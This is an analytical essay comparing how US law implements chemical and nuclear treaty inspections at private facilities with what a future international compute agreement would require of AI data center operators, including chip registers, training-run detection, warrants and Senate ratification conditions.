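# US treaty declarations and inspections at private facilities as a precedent for compute

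## The two treaties and what they require of private companies

Two treaties require private companies in the United States to report some of their ordinary business to the federal government, and can bring international inspectors to their sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons and subjects chemical plants in its member states to inspection. The US Additional Protocol, signed in 1998, gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about civilian nuclear activities in the country and more access to them. Congress made the treaties binding on companies through the CWC Implementation Act of 1998 and the Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006.

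Both treaties now come up in discussions of artificial intelligence. Several researchers have proposed international limits on compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the calculations those chips perform. Much of that compute is in privately owned data centers. No compute treaty exists, and governments may never negotiate one. If they did, the United States would have to require private data center companies to submit declarations and admit inspectors. US law already imposes similar requirements under the chemical and nuclear treaties.

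### Chemical plants and the CWC

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and over 190 states have joined it. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The ban is hard to check because many ingredients of chemical weapons have other uses. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Under the treaty text that the OPCW publishes, a toxic chemical therefore counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose.

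A government therefore cannot demonstrate compliance just by opening its arsenals, because even if it scrapped every shell, its private chemical plants could still give it the means to fill new ones. So Article VI of the treaty requires each member to place certain chemicals, and the plants that handle them, under verification. Article VII requires each member to forbid companies and individuals on its territory from doing what the state may not do, and to back the ban with criminal law. The United States has a large industry of this sort. American firms make, use and trade dual-use toxic chemicals for various legitimate reasons, according to *About the CWC* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce agency that those firms deal with.

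The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how much commercial use they have. Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous, and Schedule 3 lists former weapons and weapon ingredients that industry produces in bulk. The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals but have no scheduled chemicals on site, because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, they could produce toxic ones. These plants are the more relevant comparison for data centers, since AI chips also attract attention because of what their owners could do with them.

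### Nuclear firms and the US Additional Protocol

The nuclear regime first covered governments and their stocks of uranium and plutonium, and later reached further into private industry. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires all members except the five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept IAEA safeguards, which are technical measures for detecting whether anyone has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. For two decades, inspectors mostly checked material and facilities that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme at locations outside safeguards.

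The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol is a standard text that each country can add to its safeguards agreement. It covers the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mining through fuel production to waste, so it includes firms that never handle nuclear material. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the U.S. Additional Protocol* (2008) gives manufacturers of centrifuge rotor tubes, zirconium tubes and nuclear-grade graphite as examples. A rotor tube is a metal or composite cylinder that is harmless by itself, but an enrichment plant built with enough of them can produce material for reactor fuel or, if run for longer, for the core of a bomb. Private research on the fuel cycle is also reportable, even when it involves no nuclear material.

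The United States brought its additional protocol into force in 2009. By 2018, 133 of the 181 countries with safeguards agreements had one in force, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol* guidance.

### One treaty binds everyone, the other was a choice

The main legal difference between the regimes is how the United States came to be under them. The CWC binds all its members alike. British companies that work with certain toxic chemicals have to supply information and admit OPCW inspectors, and British officials deal with about 350 organisations a year to collect the data, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 710 OPCW inspections in China up to March 2025. American chemical companies' competitors in those countries therefore have to file paperwork too.

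The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Congress wrote in the U.S. Code's *Findings* for the 2006 act that implementing the Additional Protocol "is not required and is completely voluntary" for the United States. The United States accepted it largely for diplomatic reasons that go back to the original treaty negotiations, when countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the IAEA Safeguards Regime* (2008), the nuclear-weapon states' promise to take on similar agreements was key to winning support for the treaty. The US protocol follows the model text closely. Its main addition is a national security exclusion, which lets the government keep certain locations, activities and information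 out of declarations and inspections.

"Voluntary" here means that the United States could choose whether to join. Now that it has joined, the government owes the IAEA declarations and access. Companies never had a choice about reporting. They can refuse to let inspectors in, since the U.S. Code allows an owner to withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", but the government can then go to a judge.

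The United States could accept the Additional Protocol voluntarily because it already had a recognised status that exempted it, and no AI treaty gives any country a status like that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sketches a coalition led by the United States and China in which each side must be able to verify the other's compliance to its own satisfaction. On those terms, US negotiators who wanted inspectors in Chinese data centers would probably have to accept them at home as an obligation, which is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

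### From declaration to final report

The two regimes work in broadly the same way. A company files a declaration with a US agency, reporting specified activities, and the government forwards the data to the treaty body. Inspectors may then visit, accompanied by a US government team, and a report follows.

The chemical treaty has the more regular process. According to the *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* overview from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), companies that handle chemicals above certain quantities declare what they did in the past year and what they expect to do in the next. When the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) picks a site, it notifies the State Department, which sends the company written notice. At the same time, BIS asks whether the company consents and whether it wants help preparing. If it wants help, the host team arrives before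 the inspectors. This team of US officials, led by someone from the Commerce Department, accompanies the inspectors and decides what access is within the treaty's scope.

The inspectors bring a copy of the company's declaration. A company representative briefs them for up to three hours, usually followed by a drive around the site, which BIS calls a "windshield tour". Then they walk through the plant, following process lines and looking at storage, control equipment and waste handling. They also check whether the numbers in the production and inventory records match. At the end they draft their factual findings. The host team and the company check the draft for mistakes, and the leaders of the two teams sign it. The OPCW sends its final report, which gives no pass or fail grade, to the State Department about two weeks after the inspectors get home, and BIS passes a copy to the company.

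The nuclear treaty involves more reporting than the chemical one but far fewer visits. Companies file their reports by January 31 for the previous year. The Commerce Department runs the national database, federal agencies and Congress review its contents, and the annual update must reach the IAEA by May 15. The IAEA does not check the declarations site by site. Except at mines, it normally gives the US government a chance to resolve a question before asking to visit a location. In 2008, BIS expected at most a few such visits a year nationwide. Inspectors can look around, examine production and shipping records, take environmental samples and use radiation detectors.

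The law distinguishes between kinds of visit. A routine inspection, for which the U.S. Code points to Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), is a visit to a declared chemical site to check that its declaration is accurate, and it requires no suspicion of a violation. A challenge inspection is a visit to any site, declared or not, at the request of a member state that alleges a violation. The right to request one comes from Article IX of the CWC, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Complementary access is the Additional Protocol's name for a short-notice IAEA visit to a location, either to check that declarations are correct and complete or to settle an inconsistency. In the U.S. Code, "location" includes any point the United States has declared and any point the IAEA specifies.

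If a company refuses entry, the government needs a warrant, and which type depends on the inspection. An administrative warrant is a court order for a regulatory inspection, which a judge can grant on neutral selection criteria without evidence of a violation. A criminal warrant requires probable cause, meaning sworn evidence that gives good reason to believe someone has broken the law, and it must describe the place and the things to be searched. Under the U.S. Code provisions on chemical inspections, the government needs an administrative warrant if a company refuses a routine inspection and a criminal warrant if it refuses a challenge inspection. For complementary access, the government uses administrative warrants.

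### Which agency a company deals with

Agencies' responsibilities for chemical sites are fairly clearly divided. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* chapter makes the State Department the US National Authority, the single point of contact with the OPCW. No inspection may take place without the State Department's authorisation. BIS takes the declarations and leads the host team at every facility not owned or leased by the Department of War (formerly Defense) or the Department of Energy.

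Which agency oversees a nuclear site depends on who already regulates it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees companies that hold a licence from it, such as power reactor operators, or from a state that licenses on its behalf. Commission staff also host the IAEA during its visits to these companies. The *U.S. Additional Protocol* guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes BIS responsible for the remaining private firms, including equipment makers, hard-rock uranium mines and research groups that handle no nuclear material. Both agencies can have jurisdiction over a single property, because the Commission regulates activities inside a licensee's controlled area and BIS regulates those outside it.

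Congress also barred staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and of the two federal workplace safety agencies from taking part in complementary access at private locations. Presumably the aim was to keep a treaty visit from doubling as a pollution or safety inspection. A data center company would want to know whether, for example, antitrust or privacy regulators could join an inspection of its facility.

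No agency has this job for compute, though BIS would be an obvious candidate because it hosts inspectors under both treaties and already administers the export controls on advanced AI chips.

### What a hyperscale data center is

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The very large ones are called hyperscale data centers, and the companies behind them, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers. These companies use the computing themselves and also rent it to others. AI sites hold dense clusters of specialised processors and consume electricity on the scale of heavy industry. Data Center Frontier's *New IEA Report Contrasts Energy Bottlenecks with Opportunities for AI*, which covers work by the International Energy Agency (not the IAEA), reports that a single AI-focused site can draw as much power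 as 100,000 homes and that the largest planned campuses would draw 20 times that.

A data center can involve up to three parties. The owner has the land, the building and usually the power connection. The cloud operator installs the servers and sells time on them. The tenants run their own software on the operator's machines, often from another city or country. A hyperscaler can fill all three roles by training its own model in its own building, but it may also lease the building from a developer and rent the chips to an AI company.

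A data center's owner can read the electricity meter. The operator keeps billing records, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists their contents as chip types, chip-hours consumed, power draw and network traffic. Only the tenant reliably knows what the calculation was for. A chemical manufacturer, by contrast, usually has all the equivalent information about its own plant.

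The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has faced a milder form of the problem at chemical complexes shared by several businesses. Its *Lessons learned from industry inspections* explains that a declared plant site is determined by operational control, which need not mean ownership. Signs of control include who sets the budget and who plans production. At a data center, that test would probably identify the cloud operator as the one in control. But a tenant that rents a whole hall for a year and schedules every job on it also looks much like a plant operator.

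The comparison with a chemical plant has caught on because compute is unusually physical for something in the software industry. Ansari describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable because large training runs need conspicuous buildings and a lot of power, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and the number of calculations is a rough measure of what a model might be able to do. Like phosgene producers, the owners of compute are ordinary businesses whose equipment could also serve a purpose that a treaty restricts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explicitly models its proposal on the OPCW, with on-site audits of major data centers and challenge inspections of suspect ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a check of a data center's design during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

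The resemblance between chemical and compute inspections weakens once the inspector is inside. A chemical inspector can follow the pipes and, if necessary, ask for a sample, but a chip keeps no comparable record of last month's work, and the same chip can be used for a weather forecast or a prohibited training run. Verification is harder at sites that mix AI with other work, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours data centers that do only AI work. It would also keep them off military installations, where an inspection could expose other secrets. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors begin with ongoing physical access to the chips, whereas a routine inspection of a plant that makes Schedule 3 chemicals lasts at most 24 hours unless the host team agrees to more.

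## What a compute agreement would ask data center operators to reveal

The information inspectors would need from a data center depends on what an agreement restricts. To check a cap on the number of chips, they would need an inventory. To check a cap on the size of training runs, they would also need evidence of how the chips had been used. If an agreement banned certain training methods, someone would have to examine the training runs themselves.

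In 2025 and 2026, researchers published a number of proposals for checking compliance with a compute agreement. The proposals cover three levels of information: the location and number of chips, whether a large training run is under way and how big it is, and what a particular workload (a job running on the chips) does. At each successive level, operators would reveal more and the methods of checking are less mature.

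Proposals for compute agreements most often ask for the least revealing information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposed agreements and verification plans. Seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reports of compute usage, and only three would have verifiers re-run declared workloads to see whether the results match. Seven would also put inspectors on site.

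### Where the chips are and how many

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in 2025. It would give each government 120 days to send an international technical body a register of all chip clusters above a small size. The register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and the links between them. Governments would update it every 90 days, far more often than chemical plants file declarations, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body certified their destruction. In the United States, most of this information belongs to private companies, so the government would have to order them to report it.

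Inspectors could check such a register with existing technology. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describes visits where inspectors count chips, look for tampering, audit security and set up cameras, and estimates that this could start almost immediately. Ansari also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers checks that could help enforce US export controls, and rates on-site inspections as established but invasive. A less invasive option is a live video walkthrough directed by a remote auditor. Export enforcement could also test checks that a wider agreement would need later.

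Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from several servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from that server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Current chips are not secure enough to rule out a government doing this, so for now someone has to check their location in person.

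The main obstacle to a chip inventory is legal authority. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One is the Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility. The equivalent for a data center would be a confidential report on its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling. Krawec finds the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low, because no international body has the power to demand such a report.

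Large operators have already lost some of their secrecy. Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Smaller sites are much harder to find. The research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large facilities, located sites with 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. A declaration would add the exact number of chips, their types and how they are connected, which satellites cannot see and competitors would like to know.

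### Whether a large training run is taking place

Training sets the parameters of a model, and inference runs the finished model for its users. Most AI chips can do both, so an accurate chip inventory does not rule out a prohibited training run. Negotiators would probably define a large run by the number of calculations, or operations, it takes. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

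Compute accounting is one way to check such a limit. The operator keeps a log of what its chips did, verifiers test parts of the log, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this method's feasibility as medium and estimates that it needs less than a year of development. The accounting is complicated because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might honestly declare a run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could use the same explanation to cover a hidden job.

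Electricity use is harder to misreport if the verifier owns the meter. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. Using a meter that takes only two readings a second, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate.

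Of eight ways tested to hide a training run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector. In its strongest form, this method hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, though over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, training this way also took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. These results are promising, but the power data came from a simulation. The detector also responds to any job with a similar rhythm, and finding the rhythm does not reveal how many operations a run used.

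An agreement could also make large training runs impractical, which would reduce the need to look for them. Chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the cabling, but not see any code. The operator would reveal less but could no longer use those chips for large-scale training.

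Some proposals would have cloud companies do some of the inspecting. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check the notice before granting access to its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* includes audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to their customers, but classes them as novel. Neither arrangement would help much if the provider were also the developer, as hyperscalers often are.

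Evidence about training also reveals other information about a country's compute. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare training runs above a certain size. To verify a run, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network layout, utilisation, network traffic and information about the workload. The monitor could also learn from these how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Daley expects a vicious circle, in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and the doubts lead to demands for more access.

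### What a particular workload does

The size of a run does not show whether the developer used a banned method, or whether a job declared as inference was really training. To check, Scher and colleagues propose giving the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the operations needed, before any run above their reporting threshold. Inspectors representing the United States and China would be at the site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. They could not take data or storage devices away, but the technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training. The code, data and model are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

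Other researchers are looking for ways to confirm a declaration without reading the code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned to recognize the declared work, in this case inference and idling, and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

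The method depends on a clean reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own hardware. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold stopped the detector from noticing one of the hidden runs. The detector still raised alarms at undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it that way would have thought it was working. The experiment used one chip and a small model, and it remains to be seen how well the method works across a hall of 50,000 chips.

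An agreement could also call for recording the traffic that enters and leaves a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing so at the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world. The recordings could be used for later checks, such as re-running a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. Governments would have to build a computer for the re-run that neither side could tamper with and that would not leak the developer's model. The recordings would also provide no information about chips that the operator had not declared.

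*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that operators will probably be able to get around monitoring devices, whether inside or attached to the chips, until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are closer to ready because they need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on data center computations were not yet verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort, including installing special verification hardware and building a data center that all sides had checked. The experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief disagreed more widely about verification hardware that rival governments could rely on, with estimates ranging from two years and tens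 of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

Scher and colleagues, on the other hand, believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. The two positions differ mostly in how much access they assume. Harack and colleagues want verification that would work even for secret military and intelligence uses of AI without exposing them. Scher and colleagues rely at first on inspectors who stay with the chips, with lighter monitoring for sensitive sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. An agreement signed soon would therefore need broader inspection powers in US law than one signed after several years of engineering.

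### What the proposals offer on domestic law

Most of this research is technical and contains little about how a government would bind its own companies. Koopmanschap and Barten state that they did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Scher and colleagues, however, cite the CWC Implementation Act and the Commerce Department's regulations in their commentary on chip registers, as precedent for restricting private industry to meet a treaty commitment. They also suggest that the government could move chips into monitored facilities using the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires it to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership.

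For continuous monitoring, they point to the two resident inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at each commercial nuclear power plant, and to the federal inspectors who must be present when meat companies slaughter animals. These inspectors work for the US government, though, and the CWC Implementation Act admits inspectors from an international body only for short visits. A law to carry out the draft would have to let foreign inspectors stay on site.

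Foreign inspectors have monitored a private US facility before, on a small scale. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Utah owned by the company Hercules and checked the vehicles leaving it. They could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles at the gate but could not enter the plant, so the treaty is a weak precedent for access to the chips themselves.

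In a 2026 study published by Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared who does the inspecting in a database of 33 arms control treaties. In bilateral treaties, the two governments inspect each other 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international organisation about 47 percent of the time, and these organisations rely much more on remote monitoring. For AI, the study recommends a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. It would continuously monitor sources such as power-grid data and patterns of cloud use, and send inspectors to investigate anomalies or make routine visits to the most important sites.

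The choice of inspectors would affect the domestic law. Congress wrote the CWC Implementation Act for inspections by OPCW staff, who are international civil servants. It would probably be more reluctant to admit Chinese government officials to an American company's data center, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would require. The Uppsala study does not cover domestic law, but it predicts that inspection procedures for AI will need continuous revision because capabilities change within 6 to 24 months. That is a reason to leave technical details to agency regulations, which are easier to amend than a statute.

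Daley's hypothetical agreement would have national law require AI laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that governments first set up their own usage reports and data center audits, which an international agency would later monitor. The proposal built on reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

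### The political position in late 2026

No international agreement provides for inspections of data centers, and none appears close. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the document has no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Microsoft signed, but Google did not, nor did the United States and China, the two countries a compute agreement would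 need most.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which *Reason* magazine described in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

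Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they outline a gradual route to an agreement. In an early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most important AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers. If governments took that route, US operators might have to report their chips years before they had to admit inspectors.

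### An example campus

To illustrate what these demands would mean in practice, suppose that one operator runs a 300-megawatt site with four halls, each containing 50,000 accelerators (specialised AI chips). An AI developer leases two halls, a third serves public cloud customers and the fourth serves government customers. Each accelerator performs about 10^15 operations per second, close to the figure that Scher and colleagues give for Nvidia's H100, so each hall can perform 5 × 10^19 operations per second and the whole site 2 × 10^20.

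The operator could declare its chips fairly easily. It knows what it installed, and satellites would already have found a site that draws 30 times as much power as the smallest ones they reliably detect. Checking how the chips are used would be harder, partly because the campus is so fast. A single hall would reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about five and a half hours at full speed or eleven at half speed. Annual visits would almost certainly miss a run that short, so inspectors would need logs or meters that covered the time between visits.

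Those logs would have to be very accurate. In a 30-day month the campus could perform about 5.2 × 10^26 operations, and 1 percent of that is five times the MIRI limit. An operator who accounted for 99 percent of its capacity could still hide several prohibited runs in the rest. With a limit of 10^26 operations, a violation would take up almost a fifth of the month's capacity and be much harder to hide.

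Power meters would help in some halls more than others. Kimpson and colleagues gave the main training run 90 percent of the computing load in their simulation, but a run that filled one hall here would account for only about a quarter of the campus's load, so inspectors would probably want a meter for each hall. In the developer's halls, a meter that detected training would reveal nothing new, because the developer leased them for training. Inspectors would need to check whether a run is bigger than the developer declared, which would take records from both the developer and the operator.

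An inspector could not determine from the operator's billing records what each customer in the cloud hall is computing, and would have to get that information from the customers, many of whom might be abroad. The government hall has the same chips as the other three halls and could run the same training job, but its tenants might object even to a power meter, because the readings could show when they were busy.

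## Turning a treaty into duties that bind companies

If the United States ratified a compute agreement, the operator of that 300-megawatt campus would at first have no new legal duties. Treaties of this kind are non-self-executing, meaning they commit the government but courts cannot enforce them against private parties until Congress passes a law. Chief Justice John Roberts put the Chemical Weapons Convention in this category in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The Additional Protocol has the same limitation, and it commits the US government to supply information that is mostly in private companies' files.

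Only Congress can create a federal crime or release federal money, and an agency needs a statute to order companies to file reports. Both treaties therefore went through the same steps, but in a different order.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | US Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | January 13, 1993 | June 12, 1998 |
| Senate consent | April 24, 1997 | March 31, 2004 |
| Implementing statute | October 21, 1998 | December 18, 2006 |
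| Executive order | June 25, 1999 | February 4, 2008 |
| Commerce Department rules | December 30, 1999 | October 31, 2008 |
| In force for the United States | April 29, 1997 | January 6, 2009 |

### The chemical treaty: ratify first, legislate later

The United States signed the convention in January 1993, a week before President George H. W. Bush left office. President Clinton sent it to the Senate that November, but the Foreign Relations Committee did not approve it until April 1996, by 12 votes to 6. According to the Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), Senate leaders called off the floor vote that September, a day after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, expressed reservations. He wanted high confidence that US intelligence would detect violations and for countries such as Iraq and North Korea to join.

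By then 61 countries had ratified, and the treaty needed only 65 to take effect, with or without the United States. It was due to enter into force on April 29, 1997. The Senate approved it 74 to 26 on April 24, and Clinton ratified it the next day.

In May 1997, the Senate passed a bill to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but Congress then combined it with sanctions on suppliers of Iran's missile programme, and Clinton vetoed the package. Congress passed the CWC Implementation Act in October 1998 as part of a large spending law. Eight months later, Clinton issued Executive Order 13128, which gave the Commerce Department power to write regulations, obtain warrants and help companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006). The first regulations came out on December 30, 1999. Schedule 1 producers sent in their initial declarations in February 2000, and OPCW inspectors first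 visited a US commercial plant that May.

Article VI of the treaty gives each new member 30 days to make its initial industry declaration. The United States missed that deadline by almost three years. The government declared its own weapons stocks, which required no new legislation, but it had no power to make companies report. OPCW staff were inspecting chemical plants in other member countries while American competitors filed no declarations. The delay was awkward for the Senate, which had just resolved that the treaty served US interests only if every member complied strictly, as measured "by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply".

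### The nuclear protocol: legislate first, ratify later

The government avoided this problem with the Additional Protocol by holding back ratification until the domestic rules were in place, but the process was slow. The Senate consented almost six years after signature, and the implementing act, passed as part of a law on nuclear trade with India, took nearly three more. World Nuclear News' *USA to implement Additional Protocol* reported that officials hoped the protocol could be in force within six months, but it took just over two years.

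The U.S. Code required the President to name the responsible agencies by executive order. President George W. Bush did so in Executive Order 13458, which directed the Secretaries of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission each to issue any necessary rules. It also authorised the Commerce Department to obtain warrants for the locations it regulates. The protocol entered into force ten and a half years after signature. The delay did not put the United States in breach, because its obligations under the protocol began only once companies were bound by their own duties.

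Under the chemical treaty, 975 days passed between entry into force and the first rules requiring companies to declare anything. A compute agreement would probably have less time, since the MIRI draft allows only 120 days for the chip register. To meet that deadline, Congress would have to legislate before ratification, as it did for the nuclear protocol, but much faster than it did then. After a ten-year delay, most of the chips covered by a register designed in the signing year would have been discarded.

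Congress passed both implementing statutes as parts of larger bills. The reason may have more to do with Congress than with arms control, but a drafter should expect a compute bill to need the same treatment. The President could shorten the wait by sending Congress a draft statute with the treaty.

### What the Senate asked for in return

The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention with conditions, some of which shaped the law for companies. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's early version of the resolution (1996) had 7 conditions and 11 declarations. By April 1997, negotiators had produced 33 conditions and agreed on 28 of them. The resolution is almost as long as the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*.

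Supporters called the other five "killer" conditions, and the Senate struck them out. The Congressional Record (1997) contains the arguments against them. One would have delayed ratification until Russia had ratified and stopped all its chemical weapons activities. Another would have made the United States wait for China, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran and Iraq, which would have let the countries of most concern decide when the United States joined. A similar condition would make more sense for a compute agreement, because an agreement without China would have little point. Negotiators could write it into the treaty so that US and Chinese obligations began on the same day.

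Several of the 28 conditions in the resolution of the U.S. Senate (1997) dealt with the worries of business:

- **Searches.** The Senate insisted on the two kinds of warrant for inspections that a company refuses.
- **Samples.** No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory for analysis.
- **Leaks.** If an OPCW employee deliberately discloses an American company's secrets and the company loses money, the President must tell Congress. If the OPCW's head does not then waive the employee's legal immunity, the United States withholds half of its annual contribution until the company has a satisfactory settlement.
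- **New chemicals.** The President must notify the Foreign Relations Committee within 10 days of any proposal to add a chemical to the schedules, and later report on the likely effect on US industry.

Congress wrote the warrant and sample rules into the CWC Implementation Act. The sample rule would be hard to reconcile with the MIRI draft, which lets the technical body request copies of models. The Senate would probably insist that any copy stay in the United States. The rule on new chemicals would also be more burdensome for compute, because chemical lists rarely change, while a computing-power threshold could need revision every year or two.

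The President also had to certify that the treaty did not oblige the United States to weaken its export controls on chemicals, even though Article XI promotes trade among members for peaceful purposes. Senators would almost certainly ask for the same assurance about export controls on AI chips, and China might well demand relief from those controls in exchange for accepting inspections.

Other conditions limited the government's dealings with the OPCW. The Senate capped the regular US contribution at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and required the organisation to have an independent oversight office or lose half the contribution. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the United States could eventually lose its vote there if it withheld money. Clinton accepted all 28 conditions, but wrote in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that a condition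 cannot change how the Constitution divides authority between the branches.

### Whether foreign inspectors can have power over Americans

Some opponents thought no conditions could save the treaty. One objection at an April 1997 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, was that "it is not constitutional, and it will not work". The Senate's condition largely settled the part of the dispute about searches without a warrant. A harder question was whether foreign inspectors could have any legal power over Americans.

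John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998) that the Constitution's Appointments Clause barred OPCW inspectors from searching American plants. Under the clause, the President nominates officers of the United States and the Senate confirms them, though Congress may let the President, the courts or department heads appoint lower-ranking ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is such an officer. Yoo reasoned that the inspectors would have that kind of authority, because they would choose which plants to search and federal law would forbid anyone to obstruct them. But no American official would appoint them, give them orders or be able to dismiss them, so voters would have nobody to hold responsible for abuses.

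The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, held that the Appointments Clause applies only to people who occupy a position in the federal government, which OPCW inspectors do not. Yoo replied that Congress could then evade the clause by giving federal powers to private groups, for example by letting the campaign group Common Cause run the Federal Election Commission.

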